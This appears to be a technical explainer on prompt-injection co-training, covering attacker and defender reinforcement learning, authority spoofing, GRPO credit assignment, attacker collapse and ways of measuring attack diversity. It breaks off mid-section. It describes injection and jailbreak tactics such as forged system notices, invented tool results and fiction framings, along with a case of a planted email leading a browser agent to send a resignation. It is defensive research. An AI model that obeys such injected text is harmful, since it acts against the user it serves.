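# Attacker populations and diversity methods in prompt-injection co-training

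## What is prompt-injection co-training, and why does the attacker's variety matter?

Prompt-injection co-training hardens a language model against text written to take control of it. Developers train two models, an attacker and a defender, in the same run by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the outputs that scored well. The attacker is rewarded for writing text that diverts the defender from its task, and the defender is rewarded for finishing the task anyway. Because both models keep learning, the defender practises on attacks that change as it improves, unlike those in a fixed list of known attacks. OpenAI now uses the method in production. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker that supplied training attacks for the company's GPT-5.6 model.

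### Injection, spoofing and the ranking of sources

A language model reads the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any tool outputs as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorize. An injection is direct if someone types it into the chat, such as a customer trying to make a translation service do something other than translate. It is indirect if it is in a web page, email, file or tool output that the model reads while working for someone else.

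Suppose a user asks an email agent, a model with access to a mailbox, to summarize the morning's unread messages. One message, from a bakery, gives its new opening hours and then asks any AI assistant reading it to end the summary with a recommendation of the rye bread. An agent that adds the recommendation, instead of reporting only the opening hours, has fallen for an indirect injection. Such injections can do real damage. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user wanted a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

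The main training-based defense against prompt injection is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks message sources by trust and tells a model which to follow when instructions conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It ranked system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. Later versions add a separate level for the developer. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car-sales bot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should comply. The training data was stricter about web pages and tool outputs, treating every instruction in them as illegitimate, and the model learned to answer as though it had never read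 the instruction.

When a model trusts some sources more than others, an attacker has a reason to forge the source. In authority spoofing, an injection is disguised as text from a more trusted source, such as the system, the developer, the user or the model's own reasoning. Hierarchy training can make a good forgery more effective. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains, a model trained to respect privileged labels gives more weight to any text that carries one, including a tool output with counterfeit role markers. Other forgeries need no special formatting. The attacker in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) starts from 16 hand-written patterns, including claims to administrator status, false signs that the user's input has ended, and invented tool results.

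An attack's tactic is the way it works, as distinct from its wording and its goal. The bakery's request could arrive as a plain appeal, a notice from the mail program, or a note that looks like the agent's own earlier reasoning. These three tactics have the same goal, but an agent that has learned to disregard the plain appeal may still obey the notice.

### Why jailbreak results may not carry over

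A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its policy forbids, such as help with malware. Researchers often study jailbreaks and injections with the same tools, and much of the work on varied attackers covers only jailbreaks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the two differ in who controls the input. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and the request itself is the harm, so refusing is a complete defense. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent and the hostile text arrives mixed with data the task requires. The agent has to ignore the hostile text and still use the data, because stopping would prevent the harm but fail the user.

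The differences between jailbreaks and prompt injection affect how to read the evidence. A jailbreak defender can improve its safety score by becoming more suspicious, but the same change could make an email agent useless. Jailbreak training commonly uses a judge model to grade how harmful and detailed an answer is, whereas an injection experiment can often check a fact, such as whether a password left the machine. The tactics also overlap only partly, since an attacker who already writes as the user has much less use for a forged tool result.

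Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their 2024 training data, and robustness to jailbreaks still rose by over 30%. This shows some transfer from injection training to jailbreaks. Using jailbreak experiments to choose a method for injection relies on transfer in the opposite direction, which their experiment did not test.

### One round of co-training

A round begins with a scenario that specifies a user task, a set of simulated tools, the attacker's goal and where the attacker may write. Limiting where the attacker may write keeps the exercise realistic, because an outsider can send an email or edit a web page but cannot rewrite the agent's system prompt. In the bakery scenario, the user task is the summary, the attacker's goal is the recommendation, and the attacker may write only in the body of one message.

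The attacker then writes an injection. The training program inserts it at the chosen place and runs the defender, which reads, reasons and calls tools until it finishes or runs out of steps. Two checks determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the user's task was completed. The results are converted into rewards, which are used to update the weights of both models, and the next round starts with a new scenario.

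Co-training methods differ in when they update the attacker and the defender. ARLAS, the injection system in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), collects a batch of episodes and then updates both models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak study, freezes one model while training the other and swaps them every ten steps. When the swap came after every step, the defender was slightly less safe on average, but the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

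The check on the user's task is there to stop the defender from winning by doing nothing. An agent that halts at the first odd sentence, or never opens the mailbox, is immune to injection. ARLAS therefore gives the defender +1 only for a completed task, and −1 both when it leaks the user's data and when it merely fails or runs out of time. (The attacker gets +1 for a leak and −1 in the other two cases.) He and colleagues write the same idea as a product:

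defender reward = T × (1 − H)

T is 1 if the user's task was completed and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if the agent carried out the injected task. The defender gets a reward only when it completes the user's task without being hijacked. They also mix in clean scenarios, where the reward is just T, so that the defender keeps practising ordinary work. For jailbreaks, Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly reward helpfulness on harmless requests to discourage the model from refusing everything.

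This limits the damage but doesn't remove it. He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with the product rule on injections from an existing attacker. Its completion rate on tasks with no attack fell from 40.21% to 29.90%. Qwen3-4B, another small model, dropped less, from 61.86% to 54.64%. One cause may be that the reward is too coarse. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up early gets the same zero as an agent that obeys it, although the two need opposite corrections.

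Studies report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack achieves its goal. The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the defender completes the user's task, and studies need to measure it both under attack and on clean inputs. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at the task without being hijacked, and in some set-ups it can complete both the user's task and the injected one.

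Attack success rates can have different denominators. Wang and colleagues count episodes, while *GPT-Red*, in its test of repeated querying, counts a scenario as broken if at least one attack on it works. If each attack had a 10% chance of working, ten independent tries would break about 65% of scenarios, so the same attacker's success rate could accurately be reported as 10% or 65%.

### How GRPO assigns credit

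Most of these studies turn rewards into updates with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematical reasoning as a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization. The older method trains an additional network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the critic, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) sets out, and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Attempt i, with reward r_i, receives the credit, or advantage

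A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation.

If one of four injections written for the bakery scenario works, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation, √((0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Dividing by it gives the success a credit of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the words of the successful injection more probable in that context and the words of the other three less probable, with limits on how far a single step can move the model. A success gets less credit when more of the attempts work. With two successes, the credits would be +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and with three they would be +0.58 and −1.73.

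The defender's update applies the same formula to the defender's own rewards. If the defender finished the summary in the three episodes where it resisted, its rewards under the product rule are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The formula then gives the hijacked episode −1.73 and each of the others +0.58.

When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so comparing them provides no training signal. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero.) An attacker that never wins therefore never improves, which is why co-training rarely starts with two untrained opponents. Wang and colleagues first train both models to imitate successful episodes from larger models. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone before co-training begins. They found that the defender otherwise dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier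 than discovering good ones.

The formula uses only rewards, so a forged system notice that has already worked five hundred times scores the same as a new tactic that succeeds equally often within its group.

### The cost of a narrow attacker

A defender trains only against the attacks it is shown. If the attacker succeeds with forged system notices and then produces many variations of them, the defender may become very good at ignoring forged system notices but remain just as vulnerable to invented tool results. This narrowing, called attacker collapse, appears in both injection and jailbreak experiments. It can be hard to notice during training because the attack success rate falls as the defender learns to resist that one tactic, just as it would if the defender were becoming robust to attacks in general.

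He et al. tested whether training on injections from a more successful attacker produces a more robust defender. They compared two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both trained by reinforcement learning. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of 560 training scenarios, and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. They then used each attacker's successful injections to train a defender by reinforcement learning, and tested both defenders against three attacks not used in training. Under the most damaging attack, injections succeeded in 47.5% of test scenarios against the defender trained on PISmith's injections, and in 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

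Training on PISmith's data produced the weaker defender in three of four such comparisons, but there were only 40 test scenarios, and outside the case just described the gaps were one or two scenarios. These results show that a high attack success rate does not guarantee useful training data. The evidence is weaker for the explanation that He and colleagues prefer, a shortage of distinct tactics, which they call only likely.

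The proposed remedies fall into five families. The first replays past attackers by drawing the defender's opponents from a pool of saved checkpoints, as ARLAS does, so that the defender still faces tactics the current attacker has dropped. The second trains several attackers at once, in the hope that they will settle on different tactics. The third adds a diversity reward to the attacker's score; *CoFiBreak* (2026), a jailbreak method, gives extra reward to strategies that the other attempts in a group rarely use. The fourth trains the attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of concentrating on the best one. The fifth uses a quality-diversity archive, which sorts attacks into cells by properties such as the authority they claim and keeps the strongest in each, so a mediocre attack of a rare kind can be kept alongside an excellent one of a common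 kind.

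## How is the variety of attacks measured?

To tell whether any of these remedies works, researchers need to measure how varied a set of attacks is. They use several metrics, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same training run. Some compare the wording or meaning of the attacks, while others count the tactics the attacks use.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches agents for weaknesses to indirect injection. It reports diversity alongside attack success rate because a high success rate may come from exploiting one weakness repeatedly. A diversity figure means little unless the attacks also work, since random text is extremely varied but hijacks nothing.

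### Word overlap

The simplest measures count shared runs of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and BLEU, a score from machine translation, is roughly the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes the references from the attacks themselves. For N attacks x_1 to x_N,

self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ_i BLEU(x_i, the other attacks)

A low value means that the attacks share little wording. Some jailbreak attackers train on a variant of this score, which compares each new attack with earlier ones, as Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, explain. An n-gram distance does the same job for a single pair of attacks. If A and B are the sets of three-word runs in the two texts,

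distance(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

Both measures can count paraphrases as different attacks. "The shop opens at nine" and "the bakery opens from nine" mean nearly the same thing, but they share no run of three words, so their distance is 1, the maximum. An attacker that rewrote one forged system notice a thousand times could therefore score as high as an attacker with a thousand ideas. The three-word distance also varies little in practice. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three jailbreak training runs. The average three-word distance between attacks on the same request was 0.95 after the first update and stayed within about 4% of that value over 24 updates, although the attacks were growing much more alike by other measures.

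### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, so one minus the cosine serves as a distance. For n attacks with embeddings e_1 to e_n, the average over all pairs is

mean distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(e_i, e_j))

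This handles paraphrase better, since two wordings of one notice should lie close together. But the vector reflects everything about a text, including its subject, tone and goal, not just its tactic. In the bakery scenario, a forged notice asking for a rye bread recommendation might lie closer to a plain appeal for the same recommendation than to a forged notice asking for a password. Wang and colleagues object more generally that attacks can be far apart in wording or embedding without differing in style.

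Researchers have tried to measure variety separately from the attack's goal. *CoFiBreak* removes the component of each jailbreak's embedding that points in the direction of the attack's intent, and scores labeled strategies separately. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), also about jailbreaks, adds to self-BLEU two measures based on how far a successful prompt has moved from other prompts, such as the seed it came from. These corrections reduce the influence of the goal, but the variety that remains may still be variety of phrasing.

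### Attack diversity retention

A mean distance of 0.14 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares a trained attacker with the same model before training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, defines it for jailbreaks, using 26 harmful requests and eight attacks on each. Let d_b(u) be the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks on request b after u updates of the attacker. Then

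ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread. In one of Tava's runs, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so ADR was 0.137 / 0.228 = 0.60, a loss of 40%.

Tava counts diversity as reduced when ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval are below 0.75 and the attacker has become more successful. The 0.75 threshold is a convention. The interval is calculated by resampling the set of requests 2,000 times, so it reflects uncertainty from the choice of requests but not variation between training runs.

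Because ADR is a ratio, an attacker that starts narrow and stays equally narrow scores 1. ADR also measures variety within each request, so an attacker that settles on one tactic per request, but a different one each time, would score low even though its output as a whole is varied.

Attack length also distorts ADR. Before training, the average distance between paired attacks was 0.239 to 0.261 in the shortest third of pairs and 0.196 to 0.208 in the longest third, about a fifth less. Reinforcement learning often makes attacks longer, and in two of Tava's three runs their length roughly doubled. ADR could therefore fall even if the attacker kept the same tactics and only wrote longer attacks. When Tava compared pairs within three bands of similar length, the final values rose from 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Every interval still lay below 1, so the attacks had become less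 varied, but every interval now reached above 0.75. The matching is rough because the longest band has no upper limit and, in the two runs where attacks lengthened most, it held at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs from the eleventh update on.

### Entropy over tactic labels

Labeling each attack with a tactic avoids distances between attacks altogether. If p_k is the share of attacks that use tactic k, out of a list of K tactics, then

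normalized entropy = −(Σ_k p_k ln p_k) / ln K

This is 0 when every attack uses the same tactic and 1 when the attacks divide equally among all K. A related measure, the Gini–Simpson index,

1 − Σ_k p_k²

is the probability that two attacks drawn at random, with replacement, use different tactics. He and colleagues report both for ASPIRE, over the consequences of the attacks, the injection methods and the entry points.

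The Gini–Simpson index and normalized entropy can give different pictures of how varied an attacker is. Suppose that, from a list of eight tactics, one attacker divides its attacks equally between two, while another uses one tactic for 70% of its attacks and six others for 5% each. The Gini–Simpson index is 0.50 for both, to two decimals. Normalized entropy is 0.33 for the first and 0.55 for the second, because entropy gives rare tactics more weight. The six rare tactics add real breadth only if at least one of them works, and neither formula accounts for success.

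Tava's first study sorted attacks into seven families of tactic plus "other". One run ended with 79% of its successes in one family, and its entropy was 0.29 to 0.38 over the last four updates. In another run, whose largest family ended at 32%, entropy stayed between 0.60 and 0.71 throughout. This measure doesn't capture differences between attacks with the same label, and an attack that combines two tactics gets only one label.

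Some researchers measure diversity without a fixed list of tactics. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, build a dictionary of patterns from earlier attacks and give a new injection a high diversity score if the existing entries explain it poorly. This helps when the attacker invents new tactics, because nobody has to foresee them. However, an entry in a learned dictionary may not match any tactic a person would recognize.

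### When the measures disagree

In one of the training runs that Tava reanalyzed for the later study, the sum of squared family shares fell from 0.400 to 0.277, so the Gini–Simpson index rose from 0.600 to 0.723. Over the same updates, the mean embedding distance between attacks of the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The two measures of variety moved in opposite directions because the attacker was dividing its attacks more evenly among families while writing more similar text within each.

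The flat three-word distance in the later runs has a similar explanation. By the last few updates, in two of the three runs, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. A four-word opening contains only two three-word sequences, so two 60-word attacks that share only their opening have 2 sequences in common out of 114 and a distance of 0.98. Such a template barely affects word overlap, whereas embedding distance fell by 30% to 48% in those runs.

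A shared opening can also make different attacks look the same. Suppose two injections start with the same greeting, but one then forges a system notice while the other invents a requirement of the user's task. A count of openings would treat them as the same attack. Embedding distance makes a milder version of this error, because the shared words make the vectors more similar even though an agent might resist one injection and obey the other.

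Measured variety also depends on which attacks are counted. Tava found that successful attacks always had between 70% and 93% of the spread of the full set of valid attacks. A study that measures only successful attacks will therefore report less variety than one that measures everything the attacker writes, even for the same attacker at the same moment.

### Archive coverage and QD-score

The properties that decide which cell of an archive an attack belongs to are called behavior descriptors. In their jailbreak study, Wang and colleagues cross 14 categories of harm with 11 attack styles, which makes 154 cells. An attack's quality q is the probability that a judge model assigns to the target's answer being unsafe. Two numbers summarize the archive:

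coverage = number of filled cells / number of cells

QD-score = Σ q, over all filled cells

Against Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' method reached a coverage of 96% and a QD-score of 102.2, while the runner-up reached 74% and 80.2. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average quality of about 0.69 for their method and 0.70 for the runner-up. The higher QD-score therefore came entirely from filling more cells, not from stronger attacks.

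Coverage and QD-score can also rank methods differently. Against Gemma-2-9B, an attacker that had only imitated labeled examples covered 83% of the cells with a QD-score of 66.3, while one trained by reinforcement learning covered 75% with a score of 77.0. The imitator's attacks were weaker, but they filled more cells because any attack with the right label fills an empty cell, however poorly it works. A coverage figure therefore needs a stated standard of success. Wang and colleagues also plot an archive profile, which gives the percentage of archived attacks above each quality threshold and so shows how much coverage would remain under a stricter standard.

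Neither number reflects how often the attacker uses each tactic. Each cell keeps only its best attack, so a tactic that worked once in a thousand attempts can contribute as much as one that worked nine hundred times. Neither number can fall as the attacker makes more attempts, so comparisons are fair only when every method gets the same number of attempts, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of trained attackers.

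### One attacker or the whole run

All these measures can describe either a single checkpoint or everything the attacker has written since training began. For ARLAS, their injection system, Wang and colleagues use a cumulative average. If E is the set of embeddings from every checkpoint so far,

cumulative distance = (1 / |E|²) × Σ (1 − cos(e_j, e_k)), over all ordered pairs in E

Suppose one checkpoint always writes attack A, a later checkpoint always writes attack B, and the distance between the two attacks is 0.4. Each checkpoint's own spread is 0. If the pool contains equal numbers of attacks from both, half of the ordered pairs come from the same checkpoint and have distance 0, and half come from different checkpoints and have distance 0.4. The average distance in the pool is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

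The average distance pooled across checkpoints can keep rising even if the attacker uses only one attack at a time, as long as that attack keeps changing. If each of k checkpoints repeats a single attack that lies 0.4 from all the others, the pooled average is 0.4 × (1 − 1/k), which is 0.3 for four checkpoints and 0.36 for ten. The cumulative distance in ARLAS rose throughout training, which could reflect either this drift or a wider range of attacks at each checkpoint.

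The formula also includes each attack's distance from itself, which is always 0. These zeros lower the average more in a small pool, so the average rises slightly as the pool grows. If all the attacks are 0.4 apart, the average is 0.36 for ten attacks and 0.396 for a hundred.

The cumulative figure is still useful for a method like ARLAS, whose defender faces the combined variety of attackers from all past checkpoints. But it cannot show that the current attacker produces varied attacks. That requires measuring the variety of each checkpoint's attacks separately, using the same number of attacks each time.

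### How reliable are tactic labels?

Entropy, coverage and QD-score all require labeling each attack by tactic, and with thousands of attacks, a language model usually does the labeling. Labeling errors distort some of these measures much more than others. Suppose 1,000 attacks all use one tactic, but the model mislabels 5% of them, spread evenly over ten other tactics. Each of those ten then gets about five attacks. If any attack is enough to count a tactic as covered, coverage comes out near 100%, while normalized entropy is only 0.13.

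Wang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the labeler. They kept the attacks and quality scores fixed, had a second model relabel the styles, and recalculated the QD-scores. Their method's score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on one target model, from 93.9 to 91.9 on another and from 130.2 to 117.4 on the third, but it still ranked first on all three. Because the original labeler had also supplied part of the training reward, the attackers could have learned to exploit its quirks, but their scores fell by a smaller percentage than the runner-up's on two of the three targets. The test supports the ranking, but it does not establish that either model's labels are right, because no person checked them. Neither of Tava's studies includes a human audit of its labels.

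*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) comes closest to checking labels against human judgment, though it covers the goals of attacks, not their tactics. Two experts categorized 300 prompts that language models had already labeled by majority vote. The majority label matched one expert's choice 54.2% of the time and the other's 64.8%. The models had been divided on half of the prompts, so these rates probably understate ordinary performance. But even when the models had voted almost unanimously and both experts agreed with each other, the match was only 71.1%. The paper treats this as confirmation that unanimous models are a reliable proxy for experts, which is too generous given that the labels were wrong in more than a quarter of the clearest cases. Labels matched the experts' choices more often for narrow categories such as keylogging than for broad ones such as malware. By analogy, "forged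 tool result" may be easier to label consistently than "social pressure", though none of these studies tested injection tactics.

Deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded appears easier. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts judged 700 responses, and three language models agreed with them between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. But when successes are rare, even a poor judge can have high agreement. On a benchmark where 21% of responses were successful jailbreaks, a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 79% of the time without finding a single success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) uses this benchmark to score plain language-model judges by F1, which combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the judge reports. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.58, out of a maximum of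 1, depending on the model. Injection studies can often check an attack's outcome directly, but not its tactic.

### What a claim of wider coverage should report

To make a convincing claim that attacks are varied, researchers fix a list of tactics before training, label the attacks with at least two models, and have people check a sample of the labels. They report coverage at a stated standard of success, with the same number of attempts for every method. They also report the entropy of the labels, which reveals cells filled by only a few stray attacks, and the embedding distance between attacks with the same goal, matched for length, for single checkpoints and for the pool. Word overlap can help find near-copies but cannot support the claim by itself.

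Supporting the claim also requires the success rate and number of attempts for each tactic. The following invented figures describe an attacker that has made 1,000 attempts using four tactics.

| Tactic | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged system notice | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Invented tool result | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| False confirmation from the user | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Imitation of the agent's own reasoning | 10 | 6 | 60% |

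The overall attack success rate is 45.7%, and nearly all the successes come from one tactic. Coverage is 75% if a tactic counts after a single success, and 50% if it must succeed in at least 10% of attempts. Normalized entropy is 0.30. The tactic with the highest success rate is the one the attacker has hardly tried, which none of these measures shows. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 80%, so the researchers would need more attempts to say whether it is the defender's worst weakness.

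## Why does a trained attacker settle on one kind of attack?

If an attacker is rewarded only for success, it abandons a tactic that works fairly well once another works even slightly better, because each round of training builds on the one before.

### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose an attacker in the bakery scenario has two tactics. Forged system notices work 30% of the time and invented tool results work 20%, and the attacker starts by using each for half of its attacks. After every round, the training program multiplies each tactic's share by its success rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. In a first round of 100 attacks, 15 forged notices and 10 invented tool results succeed, so the notices' new share is 15/25 = 60%. The odds in favor of a forged notice grow by a factor of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 every round, and after ten rounds they are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1.

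| Rounds completed | Share of forged notices | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 88% | 28.8% |
| 10 | 98% | 29.8% |

The attacker has lost nearly all its variety and gained less than five percentage points of success. A defender training against it now sees an invented tool result in only about one of every 59 attacks, although that tactic still works a fifth of the time. The shares depend only on the ratio of the success rates, so tactics that worked 3% and 2% of the time would end up with these same shares.

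### How GRPO differs from the example

GRPO assigns credit to each attack relative to its group's average reward, so a tactic that works can still receive negative credit. In the opening round of the example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A forged notice receives an average credit of (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +0.12, and an invented tool result receives −0.12. The update therefore makes invented tool results rarer even though one in five succeeds. Once forged notices make up 98% of attacks, their average credit is close to zero, while invented tool results average about −0.21.

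The pace of the change also differs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, gives an equation for GRPO with two classes of output. If p is the share of the class that earns less credit, Δ is the gap in average credit and η is the learning rate, then

GRPO: dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]² Δ

The example instead follows a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For two types whose fitness differs by Δ, it is

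replicator: dp/dt = −p(1 − p) Δ

When the losing tactic's share falls from 50% to 10%, p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.09. For the same Δ, the share then shrinks at 36% of its original speed under the replicator equation and 13% under GRPO. GRPO therefore also reduces the losing tactic's share, but takes longer to remove the last of it.

GRPO can also collapse when no tactic has an advantage, although in the example two tactics with equal success rates would keep equal shares forever. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) ran GRPO on a toy problem with three equally correct answers, and the model settled on one of them even when all three started equally likely. Random sampling produced a few more copies of one answer, which was then reinforced more and sampled even more often. An answer that became rare enough to drop out of the samples did not recover. By the same logic, a tactic that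 makes up 1% of an attacker's output appears in only about 15% of groups of sixteen attacks, and it gets no reinforcement from the other groups, even if it would have worked well.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) extends the mathematics to whole strategies for solving reasoning problems. Under GRPO and two related algorithms, a strategy that gains a relative advantage becomes more probable, which further suppresses its competitors. The derivation also implies that competition between strategies plays out faster than the mix of solutions within each strategy changes.

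Other training algorithms have the same problem. *Active Attacks* (2025), a jailbreak study, shows sample prompts from attackers trained with REINFORCE, a simpler and older algorithm, and with two methods meant to encourage variety. All three attackers produced prompts from a single category. But the evidence is limited to examples, and the categories describe the type of harm requested, not the tactic.

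### AdvGRPO and the limits of entropy control

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported attacker collapse in AdvGRPO, their jailbreak co-training system. They trained Qwen2.5 attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters against a 7-billion-parameter defender from the same family, using harmful requests from a public collection called AdvBench. GPT-4.1 served as the judge. It scored each answer for relevance a, harm c and detail d, each from 0 to 10, and the attacker received

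attack reward = a × (c + d) / 200

The attacker also received a second, smaller reward for prompts that stayed faithful to the request, followed an assigned attack strategy and read coherently. Neither reward depended on how much an attack differed from others.

The attacker converged on a narrow set of framings. It almost always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel, and varied little except the phrasing. Its token entropy also fell steadily during training. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or word fragments), so the fall means the attacker became more certain what to write next.

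Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the entropy up. The first was an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards higher entropy whenever entropy drops below a set level. They applied it to the first five tokens of each attack, where they expected the attacker to choose its strategy. The second was on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy and rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel out. They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps each against GPT-4.1, then had each write eight attacks for every test request.

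| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered success by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, and raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the entropy explode and the text incoherent. OPEFO barely changed success or embedding distance. Its correction stayed small throughout, which suggests the entropy was already nearly stable in this setting. Even so, the attacks were still almost all fiction.

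Token entropy can stay high in a collapsed attacker because there are many ways to word one tactic. If every text has exactly one tactic, its entropy divides into two parts:

H(text) = H(tactic) + H(text | tactic)

The second term is the variety of wording within a tactic. Suppose an attacker always forges a system notice but chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of twenty positions. Its text entropy is 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9, and its tactic entropy is 0. An attacker that chooses evenly between two fixed texts with different tactics has a text entropy of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, all of it from the choice of tactic. An entropy bonus rewards the total, so an attacker can increase its bonus by swapping synonyms while keeping the tactic that works.

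With the bonus, the framings expanded to documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider these surface variations because each still places the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. They judged this by reading samples, and another reader might count a consultant and a novelist as two tactics. The comparison also lacks diversity figures for the untrained attacker, so it cannot show how much variety training removed. The attacker's prompt prescribed a strategy, which may have helped narrow its attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several such prompts, but they did not try this.

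They also suspect that the narrow attacks left gaps in the defender. Co-training with the larger attacker cut the success rate of HarmBench's requests from 18.8% to 4.7%, but the rate for a collection of "do anything now" jailbreaks written by internet users fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every result. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts also came from outside the training run, the success rate fell from 85.9% to 21.2%, about the same proportional drop as on HarmBench.

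### Collapse in three co-training runs

Tava set out to reproduce the collapse and measure it over time, again with jailbreaks. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests, and each attack earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. The attacker's prompt contained no strategy descriptions or examples. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on pairs of answers to learn to prefer a refusal over the harmful answer an attack had produced.

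Attack diversity retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 at the final check, after 24 attacker updates. Over the same period, the share of test requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% to 85%, from 0% to 58% and from 0% to 77%, respectively. These success rates are for attacks on the untrained defender, so they measure the attacker's progress separately from the defender's.

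In two runs the attacks became more varied before they narrowed, with retention reaching 1.41 and 1.66 in the first two updates. No run's retention fell below 0.75 before the tenth update. Retention and success then moved in opposite directions, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. Retention correlated just as strongly with the number of updates, so we can't conclude from these correlations that rising success caused the narrowing. Tava also decided to stop after seeing retention fall below the threshold in all three runs, which makes the reported uncertainty ranges somewhat too narrow.

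The mix of successful tactics also changed. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests to deliver the content in another format, such as a translation or code, fell from 53% to 16%. Claims of permission or professional authority made up at most 2.8% of successes in any update. These claims are Tava's closest category to authority spoofing, but jailbreak attackers have less use for spoofing than injection attackers do, so the low share is weak evidence of how spoofing would fare in injection training.

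### Six possible causes

Tava's follow-up examined where in the training loop the narrowing begins. It tested six possible causes: the defender's adaptation, a lasting difference in how well attacks work, the reward's reinforcement of successful attacks, the selection of attacks for each update, the size of the updates, and the diversity measure itself. Three new runs started from the same random seed. One repeated the co-training, one kept the defender frozen in its untrained state, and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

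| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Halved learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
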